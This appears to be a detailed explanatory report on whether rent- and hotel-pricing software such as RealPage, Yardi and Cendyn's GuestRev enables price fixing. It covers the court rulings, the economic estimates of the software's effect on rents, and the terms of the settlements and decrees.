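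The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this in August 2025. Writing for the court in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Bea (2025) explained that the contracts required the hotels to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but did not limit what a hotel could charge or stop it from using another program. Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If the firm tells every hotel that guests like to sleep late, all of them may start charging for late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

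The plaintiffs said GuestRev combined each hotel's own data with competitors' public prices. They did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. In a footnote, Bea wrote that the analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information.

The comparison to market research is a little too favorable to Cendyn, because a research firm tells hotels what guests want and leaves each to choose a price, whereas GuestRev recommends the price. The American Antitrust Institute argues in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the ruling wrongly exempts shared pricing software from the rule of reason, so a court need never examine its effects. That concern is reasonable for software that many competitors use, but a hotel that buys advice it can ignore has not given up any freedom to compete, and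 it is hard to see what a court would weigh. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Perlman, 2026, *Justices Won't Review Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Pricing Suit*).

In *Mach v. Yardi Systems, Inc* (2025), renters in California made a stronger allegation against Yardi and its landlord clients, that Yardi's rent-setting software did share nonpublic rents. Yardi handed over its source code early in the case. Judge Michael Markman of the Alameda County Superior Court granted summary judgment to the defendants on 6 October 2025.

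Yardi, which won the case, says the court confirmed that the software "does not, and by design cannot" use a client's confidential prices in its recommendations (Yardi, 2025). Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) also reports that the judge relied on evidence from Yardi that he called "critical". Koenig's *'Forthright' Yardi Source Code Production Beats Rent Suit* (2025) reports that Yardi's lawyers described the ruling as the first to reject such claims by looking at the code itself.

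To reach this result, the judge only had to establish which data the software used, which is much easier to read from code than what the software maximises. The ruling applies California's antitrust law and does not bind federal judges. It also would not help RealPage much, since RealPage has acknowledged using clients' lease data to advise other clients.

### Private data that shapes a competitor's rent

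In December 2023, Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee let the main complaint against RealPage and dozens of landlords proceed in *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, which combined renters' suits. He wrote that the "most persuasive evidence" of an agreement was that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that competitors did the same and that RealPage would use all of it to recommend rents.

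He reasoned that a landlord that gives away the rents on its signed leases helps its competitors, so it benefits only if it gets their data in return. Sharing the data therefore looked like part of a bargain with the other landlords as well as with RealPage. The renters also alleged that RealPage gave each client a "peer list" of the competitors whose data it would use, and that clients could ask to add names.

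To show parallel conduct, the renters alleged that landlords had once tried to keep their buildings full but, after adopting the software, raised rents even when apartments stood empty. In Atlanta, by their analysis, vacancy rates explained 83 percent of the variation in rents from 2011 to 2016 but only 19.3 percent from 2016 to 2022. Crenshaw accepted this as plausible, though he noted that several executives had described the new strategy as early as 2011, well before the alleged conspiracy began.

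He was less persuaded by graphs meant to show landlords raising rents together, because they showed only that rents had risen over a decade. He also declined to treat an executive's remark that LRO "helps us to work together" as direct evidence of price fixing. LRO handles competitors' rents differently from YieldStar and AIRM, so the remark is weaker evidence about those two programs.

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, reached a similar conclusion about hotels in July 2026. Guests had sued Cendyn and the operators of Atlantic City casino-hotels over the same family of software as in Las Vegas. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the guests had not explained how Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal, holding that the guests had alleged pooling clearly enough and could not be expected to explain proprietary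 software before seeing it.

The trial judge had also considered it significant that the hotels adopted the software at different times over 14 years. The appeals judges disagreed, because the alleged conspiracy was the hotels' continued use of the software after mid-2018, not their initial adoption of it. This reasoning also matters for RealPage's clients, who joined at different times.

Casino-hotels have an unusual reason to cut room rates, since guests drawn by a cheap room may lose money in the casino. But the guests alleged that in 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping rates up as occupancy fell. That goes too far, because prices in general rose over those years and the pandemic had disrupted travel. The hotels' revenue mix had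 also changed. In state reports that the judges cited in a footnote, casino revenue fell from about 72 percent of the hotels' total in the earlier report to 55 percent in the 2019 one, while the share from rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. A hotel that depends more on its rooms has more reason to raise room rates, although higher rates would also increase that share.

Both Crenshaw and the Third Circuit quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC, who asked whether it would be acceptable for "a guy named Bob" to collect confidential pricing strategies from every company in a market and then tell them all what to charge. If not, she said, an algorithm probably shouldn't do it either. The comparison shows that competitors can't avoid antitrust law by replacing a person with a program. It is less helpful for deciding how closely companies must follow the recommendations for there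 to be an agreement.

### Whether the appeals courts disagree

In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts that could lead to Supreme Court review. But the plaintiffs made different claims. According to Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026), the Las Vegas complaint did not allege that the hotels exchanged confidential prices through the software, while the Atlantic City complaint did. Holland & Knight (2026) found that trial judges had made the same distinction, dismissing cases in which plaintiffs did not allege that private data was pooled.

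However, the two complaints describe largely the same products, and GuestRev presumably works the same way in both cities. If Cendyn can show that it never used one hotel's data to advise another, the Atlantic City case could end the way the California case against Yardi did. The Third Circuit did not determine how the software works. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) stresses that the decision does not declare Cendyn's tools unlawful.

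### Promising to follow the recommendations

If competing landlords promise each other to charge what the software recommends, they are fixing prices. Bea wrote that such a promise between hotels would "undoubtedly" violate section 1, and that hotels could not escape liability just because the recommendations were not binding. The Third Circuit agrees that occasional overrides don't undo an agreement. If Ann and Ben agree to charge $1,900 and Ben secretly rents out one apartment for $1,850, they have still fixed prices.

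The promise is hard to prove. Crenshaw noted that the renters had not alleged any direct agreement or communication between landlords. Plaintiffs have instead tried to infer an agreement from how often companies accept the software's recommendations and how hard the vendor makes it to refuse them. In Atlantic City, the guests alleged that the hotels accepted 90 percent of recommendations, that only selected employees could override a price, and that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode prices.

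The 90 percent figure may describe Cendyn's clients in general rather than these hotels, because the Las Vegas plaintiffs took the same number from Cendyn's marketing. In the RealPage case, the renters alleged a rate of 80 to 90 percent, well above the rate under RealPage's own definition. The Third Circuit said that a claim might fail if the companies "routinely varied" from the recommended prices. Landlords using RealPage could rely on that, but the renters would answer that charging slightly less than the recommended rent is hardly independent pricing.

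Crenshaw declined to apply the per se rule to RealPage. Some landlords had become clients years before the alleged conspiracy began, and even by the renters' own figures, landlords departed from 10 to 20 percent of the software's recommendations. RealPage monitored its clients, but the renters had not alleged that it or the landlords could expel or punish anyone who ignored the recommendations. He was also reluctant to condemn a new business practice automatically before economists had studied it.

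The choice of rule affected a separate complaint by student renters, which Crenshaw dismissed in the same ruling. He found it plausible that the student-housing landlords had conspired. One former Greystar manager had allegedly accepted 98 or 99 percent of the software's rent recommendations. But under the rule of reason, unlike the per se rule, the students also had to show market power, and they had not plausibly alleged it across the regional markets they described, according to Mondaq (2024).

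A year later, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle took the opposite approach in *Duffy v. Yardi*, ruling that renters had plausibly alleged per se price fixing by Yardi and its landlord clients. Holland & Knight (2024) described this as a departure from all earlier decisions on algorithmic collusion. Lasnik found that the renters had adequately alleged "both invitation and acceptance", according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge in Washington applies per se treatment for algorithmic pricefixing claims*. He did not treat the software's novelty as a reason for caution, writing that "as technology has evolved, so too have methods of price fixing", as quoted by PYMNTS.

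The judges differed partly over what the landlords had agreed to do. If they agreed only to pool data, Crenshaw was right to ask about its effects. If they agreed to let the software set their rents, Lasnik's approach is better, and some of Crenshaw's reasons seem misplaced. A 10 or 20 percent override rate may suggest that the landlords had not agreed on prices, but it does not make an agreement on prices a less harmful kind of agreement.

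Lasnik's ruling addressed only the complaint. Yardi has since asked him to decide the case in its favour without a trial, and the renters were opposing that request in March 2026, according to *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* (Monterose, 2026). Later that month, he dismissed ten property managers from other states because his court lacked jurisdiction over them, as Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026) reported. The dismissal did not address whether they had fixed prices.

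The California ruling on Yardi's source code is a bigger problem for the Seattle renters, but it may not defeat their case. PYMNTS reports that they also alleged the software let landlords contact competitors through market surveys. Landlords could share rent figures that way even if the pricing program never used another client's data.

The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether a contract requiring a landlord to charge whatever the vendor decides restrains trade by itself, when the landlord has promised nothing to other landlords. Bea expressly declined to answer that question. RealPage's auto-accept feature does not impose such a requirement because it is optional.

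### Programs that learn to keep rents high

Landlords might also end up with high rents without sharing a vendor or any data. In the earlier example of two identical buildings that both charged $1,875, a landlord who undercut the other gained $1,172 a month. Suppose each landlord has its own program that learns by trying different rents. If one program cuts the rent, the other responds by charging $1,667, and the first ends up there too, each building collects $1,157 a month less than at $1,875. Two months at $1,667 would therefore more than cancel one month's gain from undercutting.

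After enough episodes like this, both programs could learn to stay at $1,875, the rent a cartel would charge. They would have reached it by reacting to public prices, without any agreement among landlords. Under current case law, this is lawful. Bea wrote that similar conduct does not violate section 1 even when competitors consciously respond to each other's decisions.

It is less clear how often this would happen with apartments. Leases usually last a year, so retaliation affects only the apartments currently available, and a competitor's price cut would be hard for a real program to distinguish from a fall in demand. Better predictions can also encourage competition. The Third Circuit cited Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), which found that better demand forecasts make a company more tempted to undercut its competitors when customers are willing to pay high prices.

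People disagree about whether the law should cover such programs. The judges in the Atlantic City case acknowledged concerns that existing antitrust doctrine may not be able to handle future technology. But if section 1 covered every program that responds sensibly to competitors' prices, a landlord would have trouble knowing how to set a rent legally. Ben was allowed to follow Ann's listing, and it would be odd to forbid him from using a computer to do the same.

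### Whether giving a vendor pricing power is an agreement

The renters' case against a common vendor depends on several claims, some much better supported than others:

1. Each landlord lets the vendor use its private data to advise competitors. RealPage acknowledges this for YieldStar and AIRM, while the California judge found that Yardi's software did not do it.
2. Each landlord knows that its competitors do the same. If clients really could review peer lists and suggest additions, as the renters alleged, large landlords would find this hard to deny.
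3. No landlord would contribute its data unless its competitors did too. The landlords can answer that they wanted accurate forecasts and that data was part of the price. Banks send their records to credit bureaus and expect to benefit from other banks' records, but they have not thereby agreed on interest rates.
4. Each landlord largely leaves its rents to the vendor and expects its competitors to do so. This depends on the disputed acceptance rates, and on what landlords knew about each other's.
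5. The landlords have therefore agreed to let one company set their rents.

The landlords argue that each bought a tool for its own reasons, such as saving staff time or avoiding too many vacancies at once. They signed separate contracts in different years and could refuse any recommendation.

Landlords may still have conspired even if each had its own reasons for using the software. Crenshaw relied on *United States v. Masonite*, a 1942 case in which the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among companies that had each negotiated only with the hub. Each company had wanted its contract regardless of what the others did, but carried on after learning that the contract was part of a larger arrangement. The Court had already held in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* that competitors can conspire by accepting an invitation to join a plan, even if they never discuss it with each other.

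But the companies in those cases had accepted terms about prices, while a landlord that joins RealPage's data pool accepts terms about data and may still override the recommended rent. The data pool is good evidence of an agreement to exchange information, and a court can judge that kind of agreement by its effects. To prove price fixing, the renters need further evidence that landlords were committed to the recommendations and counted on one another to follow them.

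Internal emails would probably be more useful than the software's code for determining whether landlords had an agreement. A landlord would have trouble claiming that it acted alone if, before buying the software, it asked which nearby competitors had signed up, or if it kept an unprofitable rent because it expected them to do the same. A landlord that bought the software when no nearby competitor was using it would have a much better defence.

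The main RealPage litigation is unlikely to resolve whether using the same pricing software amounts to an agreement. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the Tennessee court approved the landlords' settlements with renters in October 2026, but quotes a legal expert who said this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says the court "has not decided who is right or wrong".

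## Whether rent-setting software has raised rents, and by how much

Whether the software raised rents is a separate question from whether landlords agreed to share data, since either could have happened without the other. Economists have tried to measure the software's effect using rent data. They have to separate it from the effects of other characteristics of the buildings that use the software, and then work out how much comes from coordination among landlords and how much from better forecasting.

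### Why a simple comparison misleads

The most detailed study is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). In its data, rents were typically about 27 percent higher in buildings whose managers used pricing software. But landlords could have charged more for those buildings without the software, because the buildings were 15 years newer on average and 68 percent of them were in the top quality class, compared with 35 percent of the others.

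In a student project, *Investigation of Alleged ‘Algorithmic Collusion’ In Rental Housing*, Majidzadeh, Davies and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such differences by pairing 5,089 buildings run by companies named in the RealPage lawsuits with others of similar size, height, age and occupancy. Rents in the companies' buildings were still 23 cents more per square foot each month, or $184 for an 800-square-foot apartment. However, the matching accounted for metropolitan area but not neighbourhood, so some of the $184 may be due to better locations.

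Even if two buildings were identical, a higher rent in the one using the software would not prove that their landlords were coordinating. Suppose both charge $1,800 when a large employer opens nearby. One manager learns from the software within days that tenants would pay $1,900, while the other takes a year to notice. Renters in the first building pay more during that year, although neither landlord has considered the other's profits.

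Calder-Wang and Kim work out what each explanation predicts:

| Comparison | Software helps landlords respond faster to demand | Software helps landlords coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a weak market | Users charge less and have fewer vacancies | Users charge at least as much and have more vacancies |
| Users and non-users in a strong market | Users charge more and have more vacancies | The same |
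| Users with many or few neighbours on the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents are higher and occupancy lower where there are many |

Rents in boom years cannot show whether landlords who use the software are coordinating or responding faster to the market. A recession can show whether they respond faster, but the best evidence of coordination comes from comparing neighbourhoods. In a boom, landlords who are slow to raise rents charge too little and attract tenants who might have rented from software users. If users are only responding faster, they can charge more and still fill more apartments where there are fewer slow landlords. If they are coordinating, they accept more vacancies in return for higher rents.

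### Rents in the recession and the recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim used Moody's data on annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 50 metropolitan areas. They looked for users of pricing software in archived conference surveys, vendors' press releases and social media. Once they identified a management company as a customer, they counted its buildings as users from then on. By this measure, 25 percent of the buildings and 34 percent of the apartments used pricing software by 2019.

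The Moody's data listed each building's manager only as of 2019. The study might therefore count a building that changed managers in 2016 as a user years too early. Such mistakes would usually make users and non-users look more alike, so the real differences may be larger than the study found.

In buildings constructed before 2005, users of rent-setting software charged about 3.7 percent less in 2009 than non-users in the same metropolitan area and price tier. In 2015, during the recovery, they charged about 2.7 percent more than non-users, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower.

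The rent cuts in 2009 support RealPage's statement to ProPublica that its software can lower rents when demand drops. The evidence that the cuts filled apartments is weaker. The researchers' preferred method showed users' occupancy 0.4 percentage points higher that year, but the difference could be due to chance, and another of their methods showed slightly lower occupancy.

### Rents where many neighbours use the same software

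The researchers then compared users in different census tracts, which are small areas within a city. The table shows what their estimates imply if the share of nearby apartments on the same software rises by 30 percentage points:

| Software | Rent | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| YieldStar | 1.2% higher | 1.2 points lower |
| LRO | 2.2% higher | 1.7 points lower |

Coordination among landlords would produce this pattern. Strong demand cannot easily explain it, because it should make buildings fuller. Rising costs could also explain it if landlords' costs rose fastest in the neighbourhoods where the software spread.

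The LRO result fits poorly with the theory that pooling private data caused the harm. LRO relied on rents that its users typed in, yet the effect was at least as strong as YieldStar's. Either landlords can coordinate through such software without pooling private data, or something else explains part of the pattern.

### Testing competition against coordination

To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled renters' choices in ten cities, including Atlanta, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle. Their test had four steps:

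1. They estimated how many tenants each building would lose if it raised its rent, and where those tenants would go.
2. They calculated the *markup*, the gap between the rent and the cost of letting one more apartment, that would maximise each landlord's own profit. They then calculated the larger markup that would maximise the joint profit of everyone using the same software.
3. They subtracted each markup from the actual rent, which gave two estimates of every building's costs.
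4. They checked which estimates behaved more like real costs. A building with many similar competitors should have a lower markup, but having similar competitors should not change what it costs to run. If a theory's cost estimates vary with the competition, it has probably got the markups wrong.

In data from 2009 to 2017, coordination among users of the same program fitted significantly better than competition, for both YieldStar and LRO. The researchers found no significant evidence that users of one program coordinated with users of the other. After RealPage bought LRO, the test could not distinguish competition from full coordination among all RealPage customers, although partial coordination fitted the data better.

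The test can only show which of two theories fits better, not how the rents came about. The researchers acknowledge that a mistaken estimate of demand could have the same effect. They call the rents "coordinated" because the markups fit joint profit maximisation, not because they found an agreement.

Full coordination added an estimated $24.90 a month to the average rent charged by the software's users in 2019, or 1.4 percent of $1,798. The middle half of the estimates ran from about $9 to $37. If all of RealPage's customers had coordinated after the merger, the average increase would have been $53, or 3 percent.

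These effects are much smaller than the 12.5 percent increase in the earlier two-landlord example. Tenants in the study were more sensitive to rent than those in the example, and about 79 percent of those who left one of the buildings moved to housing outside the Moody's data. Only some of the rest would have chosen a building with the same software, so each landlord gained little when other users raised their rents.

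RealPage's figures imply that its programs covered about 4.2 million apartments. At an extra $24.90 a month per apartment, renters would have paid about $1.25 billion more a year. The paper's yearly total is $1.5 billion, which does not match its monthly total of $105 million.

The $24.90 estimate also depends on how fully landlords coordinated, since partial coordination would have added less. The test favoured every level of coordination the researchers tried over none, so it is better evidence that some coordination occurred than of how much. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any increases by landlords who did not use the software but raised rents because their competitors did.

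### The White House estimate

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a larger estimate in December 2024. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* put the cost of coordination at $70 a month for each apartment priced with RealPage's software, or 4 percent of the rent, and the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion.

The council assumed that landlords coordinated, citing an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, and did not test this itself. It also used that draft's estimates of how renters respond to rent increases. Its figure therefore extends their work and does not independently confirm it.

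The calculation relies on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage of tenants that landlords lose when they raise rents by 1 percent. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), one building would lose 4.79 percent of its tenants if it raised rents alone, while apartment buildings would lose 1.93 percent if they all raised rents together. The council assumed that the loss for a group of landlords falls between these figures in proportion to the group's share of apartments.

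Suppose a quarter of a city's apartments use one program and rent for $1,800. The group's elasticity is:

4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93) ≈ 4.08

A landlord maximising profit sets its rent so that:

(rent − cost) ÷ rent = 1 ÷ elasticity

If the landlords coordinate, this implies a cost of about $1,358 per apartment. At the same cost and with the single-building elasticity of 4.79, each landlord would charge about $1,717. Coordination therefore raises each tenant's rent by $83 a month.

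Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised their median elasticities to 3.00 and 1.30. The same example shows how much the answer depends on them:

| | Elasticities the council used | Revised elasticities |
|---|---|---|
| Group's elasticity | 4.08 | 2.58 |
| Implied cost per apartment | $1,358 | $1,101 |
| Rent without coordination | $1,717 | $1,651 |
| Monthly cost of coordination | $83 | $149 |

The revision nearly doubles the result, yet Calder-Wang and Kim's own calculation gives only about $25. The years and cities differ, but the council's shortcut probably explains much of the gap. Calder-Wang and Kim's figure is more credible because their model estimates where each building's tenants would go, while the shortcut uses only the group's share of apartments.

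The Council of Economic Advisers called its $3.8 billion cost estimate a lower bound, because other landlords may also raise rents when software users do. That is reasonable if the users coordinate fully, but the true cost could be lower if they coordinate only partly. The council also left out any benefit from better forecasting, so its estimate does not measure the software's overall effect on rents.

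Estimates for individual cities vary mainly with how widely landlords use the software. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the software added $181 a month to rents in Atlanta, according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Atlanta renters* (2024), and $34 in Los Angeles, according to PYMNTS. These are averages for apartments using the software, not for every renter in the city. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

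### The 2017 merger and the local bans

A sudden change in who uses the software, or in what it does, could be a better test than comparing buildings whose managers chose it. RealPage's purchase of LRO in December 2017 looked like such a change, because it gave many competing landlords the same vendor without changing who owned their buildings.

Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the year after the merger that gave RealPage a second rent-setting program. Majidzadeh and colleagues used Zillow's rent index to compare metropolitan areas where the merged company had high and low market shares, and found no consistent effect either. But RealPage kept the two programs and their databases separate, so the rents they recommended may not have changed, which makes the merger weak evidence on whether the software raises rents.

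Local bans might provide a stronger test. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) notes that asking rents rose 16.9 percent in a year in San Francisco and 7.3 percent in New York City, both subject to bans. This shows little about the effect of the bans, because the piece does not compare these cities with similar ones without bans. Governments may also be more likely to ban the software where rents are already rising quickly.

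Since 14 October 2024, San Francisco has banned rent-setting software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data, according to the San Francisco Rent Board's *New law prohibits algorithmic devices used to set rents in San Francisco*. Landlords can still use software that relies on public data. A researcher could compare buildings that used the banned software before the law took effect with similar buildings nearby that did not. If the software had helped landlords coordinate, rents in the buildings that used it should fall relative to the others, and occupancy should rise. The same method could test the effect of the limits on recent data in RealPage's settlement.

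Pooling data can change rents even if every landlord still competes. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to separate this effect from coordination by identifying rents too high for better information alone to explain. Such rents would require landlords to punish competitors who undercut them.

### The case against a large effect

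Critics say the country's housing shortage is the real reason rents are high. The Council of Economic Advisers agreed that undersupply was the root cause, and Calder-Wang and Kim's figures support this. Average rent in their ten-city calculation rose by $484 between 2011 and 2019, while the estimated cost of coordination rose by only about $13. But a shortage does not explain why rents rose and occupancy fell where more neighbours used the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings in the same metropolitan area, price tier and year, so a citywide shortage would have affected all of them.

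Another objection is that the software's market share is too small to affect rents much. RealPage's programs cover only about a tenth of American rentals, but use varies widely by area. In Irvine, California, companies using pricing software managed 72 of the 78 buildings in the Moody's data, while in the Milwaukee area they managed 3 percent. Canada's Competition Bureau (2025) closed its investigation because landlords there had not used such software widely enough to harm competition substantially. It also found that they had cut back since late 2024, after public criticism. The Bureau's conclusion is a good reason to doubt large effects where few landlords use the software, but it doesn't show whether the software raised rents in Irvine.

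RealPage's defenders also point out that managers often override its recommendations. This is a stronger objection to the White House estimate, which assumes full coordination, than to the neighbourhood comparison. Calder-Wang and Kim used the rents that landlords asked for, which already reflected any overrides. Frequent overrides would still be a reason to think the full-coordination figure of $24.90 is too high.

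Doane, Froeb and colleagues make the most developed economic criticism in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*. They argue that landlords gain little from coordinating because apartment buildings are nearly full. If Ann raises her rent and Ben has no empty apartments, her tenants cannot move to his building, so her increase brings him no extra profit for the two to share. They note that average occupancy was 94.3 percent in February 2026.

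This helps explain why the estimated effect is close to 1.5 percent, rather than the double-digit increases typical of cartels, but it does not show that the effect is zero. A 200-apartment building at 94.3 percent occupancy still has about 11 vacancies, and more apartments become available as leases end. Landlords also partly choose their occupancy rate, which averaged only 91.6 percent in the buildings that used pricing software.

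Doane and colleagues also argue that data sharing can lower rents. A landlord who knows that a competitor has many empty apartments may cut its own rent to attract tenants, and better forecasts give landlords less reason to hold an apartment empty for someone who might pay more. Both effects are plausible. But if the Justice Department is right that RealPage's software would not recommend rents below the lowest market rent, the software limited the rent cuts the argument depends on. Two of the four writers, Froeb and Tschantz, have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, which is a reason to check their assumptions carefully but not to dismiss their model.

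RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of nonpublic data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*). RealPage told landlords in its marketing to expect 3 to 7 percent more revenue (Botros, 2024, *Here’s how much landlords’ software is to blame for your high rents*). Filling every apartment in a building that was 94 percent full would raise revenue by 6.4 percent if rents stayed the same. A 7 percent increase would therefore require higher rents, and even a 3 percent increase would require much higher occupancy if rents fell. Calder-Wang and Kim, however, found that users of the software had higher rents and lower occupancy during the recovery.

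### How much, and for which renters

The best-supported estimate is that coordination added about 1 to 1.5 percent to rents in buildings using the software in the late 2010s, or roughly $20 to $25 a month on an $1,800 apartment. The increase could be around 3 percent if RealPage's customers later coordinated across all its programs. The White House's estimate of 4 percent is harder to defend as a national average.

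Renters in buildings that used rent-setting software may have paid somewhat more in years of strong demand because the software responded faster to changes in demand. From 2015 to 2018, landlords who used it charged 2 to 3 percent more than comparable landlords who didn't, a difference that includes any effect of coordination among them. In 2009 the software probably saved some renters money.

The estimates apply mainly to renters in large, professionally managed buildings. The effect was probably larger in places such as Irvine and parts of Seattle, where many neighbouring buildings used the same program, and close to zero where few did. Renters in other apartments nearby may also have paid more, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. There is little evidence on whether the cost falls more heavily on minority renters, a question that *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under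 Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) examines.

These findings are less certain for current rents because Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, before RealPage introduced AIRM, the program that trains its models on competitors' private data. AIRM might have made coordination easier, or it might mainly have improved landlords' forecasts.

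## What the RealPage settlements and the new pricing laws require

Dozens of landlords accused of fixing rents through RealPage's software have agreed to pay renters and state governments about $383 million. RealPage's own settlement with the Justice Department includes no payment and no admission of wrongdoing, according to ProPublica. The settlement sets detailed rules for how the most widely used rent-setting software may work. Some states and cities have passed laws with different rules.

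### Who has settled

| Who settled | With whom | When | Payment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortland | Justice Department | Proposed January 2025 | None | Stop using outside rent-setting software, or accept a monitor |
| Greystar | Justice Department | Proposed August 2025, approved March 2026 | None | No software that relies on competitors' sensitive data |
| RealPage | Justice Department | Proposed November 2025 | None | Limits on data and software features, and a monitor |
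| LivCor | Justice Department | Proposed December 2025 | None | Limits on data and on outside software |
| Greystar | Nine states | Awaiting court approval in March 2026 | $7 million | Not reported |
| LivCor | The same nine states | Approved June 2026 | $7 million | Limits on data and on outside software |
| Willow Bridge | Justice Department | Proposed July 2026 | None | Limits on data and on outside software |
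| Greystar | Kentucky | July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two landlords | District of Columbia | September 2026 | $9.3 million | Not reported |
| Dozens of landlords | Renters' class action | Approved October 2026 | $359.925 million | Changes to business practices |

Greystar has several settlements because each government or group of renters has its own claims. The judge approved its federal decree on 2 March, according to *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026), but the decree did not end the states' claims. Courthouse News reported the separate $7 million deal with the states at the same time. Greystar also settled with Kentucky in July, according to Law360's *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*.

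None of LivCor's $7 million payment to nine states is set aside for renters. The Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026) lets the states spend it on antitrust enforcement, consumer protection or any other purpose their laws allow. The judgment describes the payment as "not a penalty", and LivCor denies wrongdoing. Renters can still sue LivCor, and the states can still seek damages on renters' behalf. A federal judge entered the judgment in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

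The class settlement is by far the largest. A year earlier, the landlords' deals with renters totalled $141 million. Landlords that have joined since then include WinnResidential, which rejected Mikhail Arroyo's application in the CrimSAFE case. RealPage has not joined, and the court dismissed the renters' claims only against the landlords that settled.

RealPage seems to be negotiating its own deal with the renters. In October, a Tennessee judge refused to let state attorneys general join talks over a "possible settlement" but said he would consider their objections to its terms, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*.

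### What RealPage has to change

It is unclear whether the court has given final approval to RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department. The department received eight public comments and still supports the settlement, according to the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026). In the meantime, RealPage has to follow the settlement's terms under an order filed with it. Most of the terms apply 180 days after the court signed that order, so they took effect around late May 2026 if the court signed it promptly.

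The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different rules for calculating rents and for training the models used to calculate them. When RealPage's software calculates a rent for Ann's building, it may use Ann's own records and Ben's advertised rents, but generally not the rents in Ben's signed leases. This is a large change for YieldStar and AIRM, which used competitors' lease records every night.

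RealPage may still train its models on competitors' private data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) treats a lease as no longer active once its records have been stored for 16 months, because few leases last longer than a year. Data from an 18-month lease could therefore be used for training two months before the lease ends.

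RealPage may use competitors' private rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. It may not use them to calculate a market rent or to rank a building against its competitors.

The decree also bars RealPage's three existing models from learning how tenants differ within a state, such as between Dallas and Houston, though they can learn how tenants differ between states. Any new model trained on competitors' private data must treat the whole country alike. The Justice Department reasons that a state is usually larger than a local housing market, so a statewide pattern is unlikely to help neighbouring landlords coordinate. That reasoning fails in Washington, D.C., because the decree counts it as a state and a "statewide" model there could learn about tenants in a single city.

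The decree also changes the features that the government said kept rents high:

| Feature | How it worked, according to the complaint | Under the decree |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | Allowed changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week by default | Each user must choose its own limits |
| Market range | Recommendations could go above the range but not below it | Users must be able to let recommendations go as far below the range as above it |
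| Revenue protection | Lowered the target number of leases when a building could not reach it | Banned, except for rounding |
| Sold-out mode | Recommended the highest rent that competitors charged | May use only the building's own information |
| Governor | Recommended the recent average if the best rent for today would bring in less revenue than yesterday's | Must limit increases and decreases by the same percentage, which the user chooses |
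| Overrides | Required a business reason, and could lead to a dispute with a pricing adviser | RealPage may not obstruct or discourage them |

These changes could have lowered the rent in the earlier example, in which the software recommended $1,800 and cut the building's target from ten leases to seven. Under the decree, the software would have to keep the target of ten. If the landlord allowed recommendations up to 6 percent outside the range, it could also recommend $1,700, the rent at which the building was expected to sign all ten leases. But a landlord could still rule out recommendations below the range, as long as recommendations above it were ruled out too.

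RealPage must also stop collecting private data through phone surveys for use in rent recommendations. It may keep using some survey data collected before October 2024. It must not lead discussions of pricing strategies, or of market trends based on private data, at its meetings for landlords.

A monitor chosen by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, or up to four and a half if the government extends the term. The monitor can inspect the code, and doing so would be the best chance yet to find out whose revenue the software maximises. But the monitor's reports are confidential, so renters may learn the answer only if it comes out in court.

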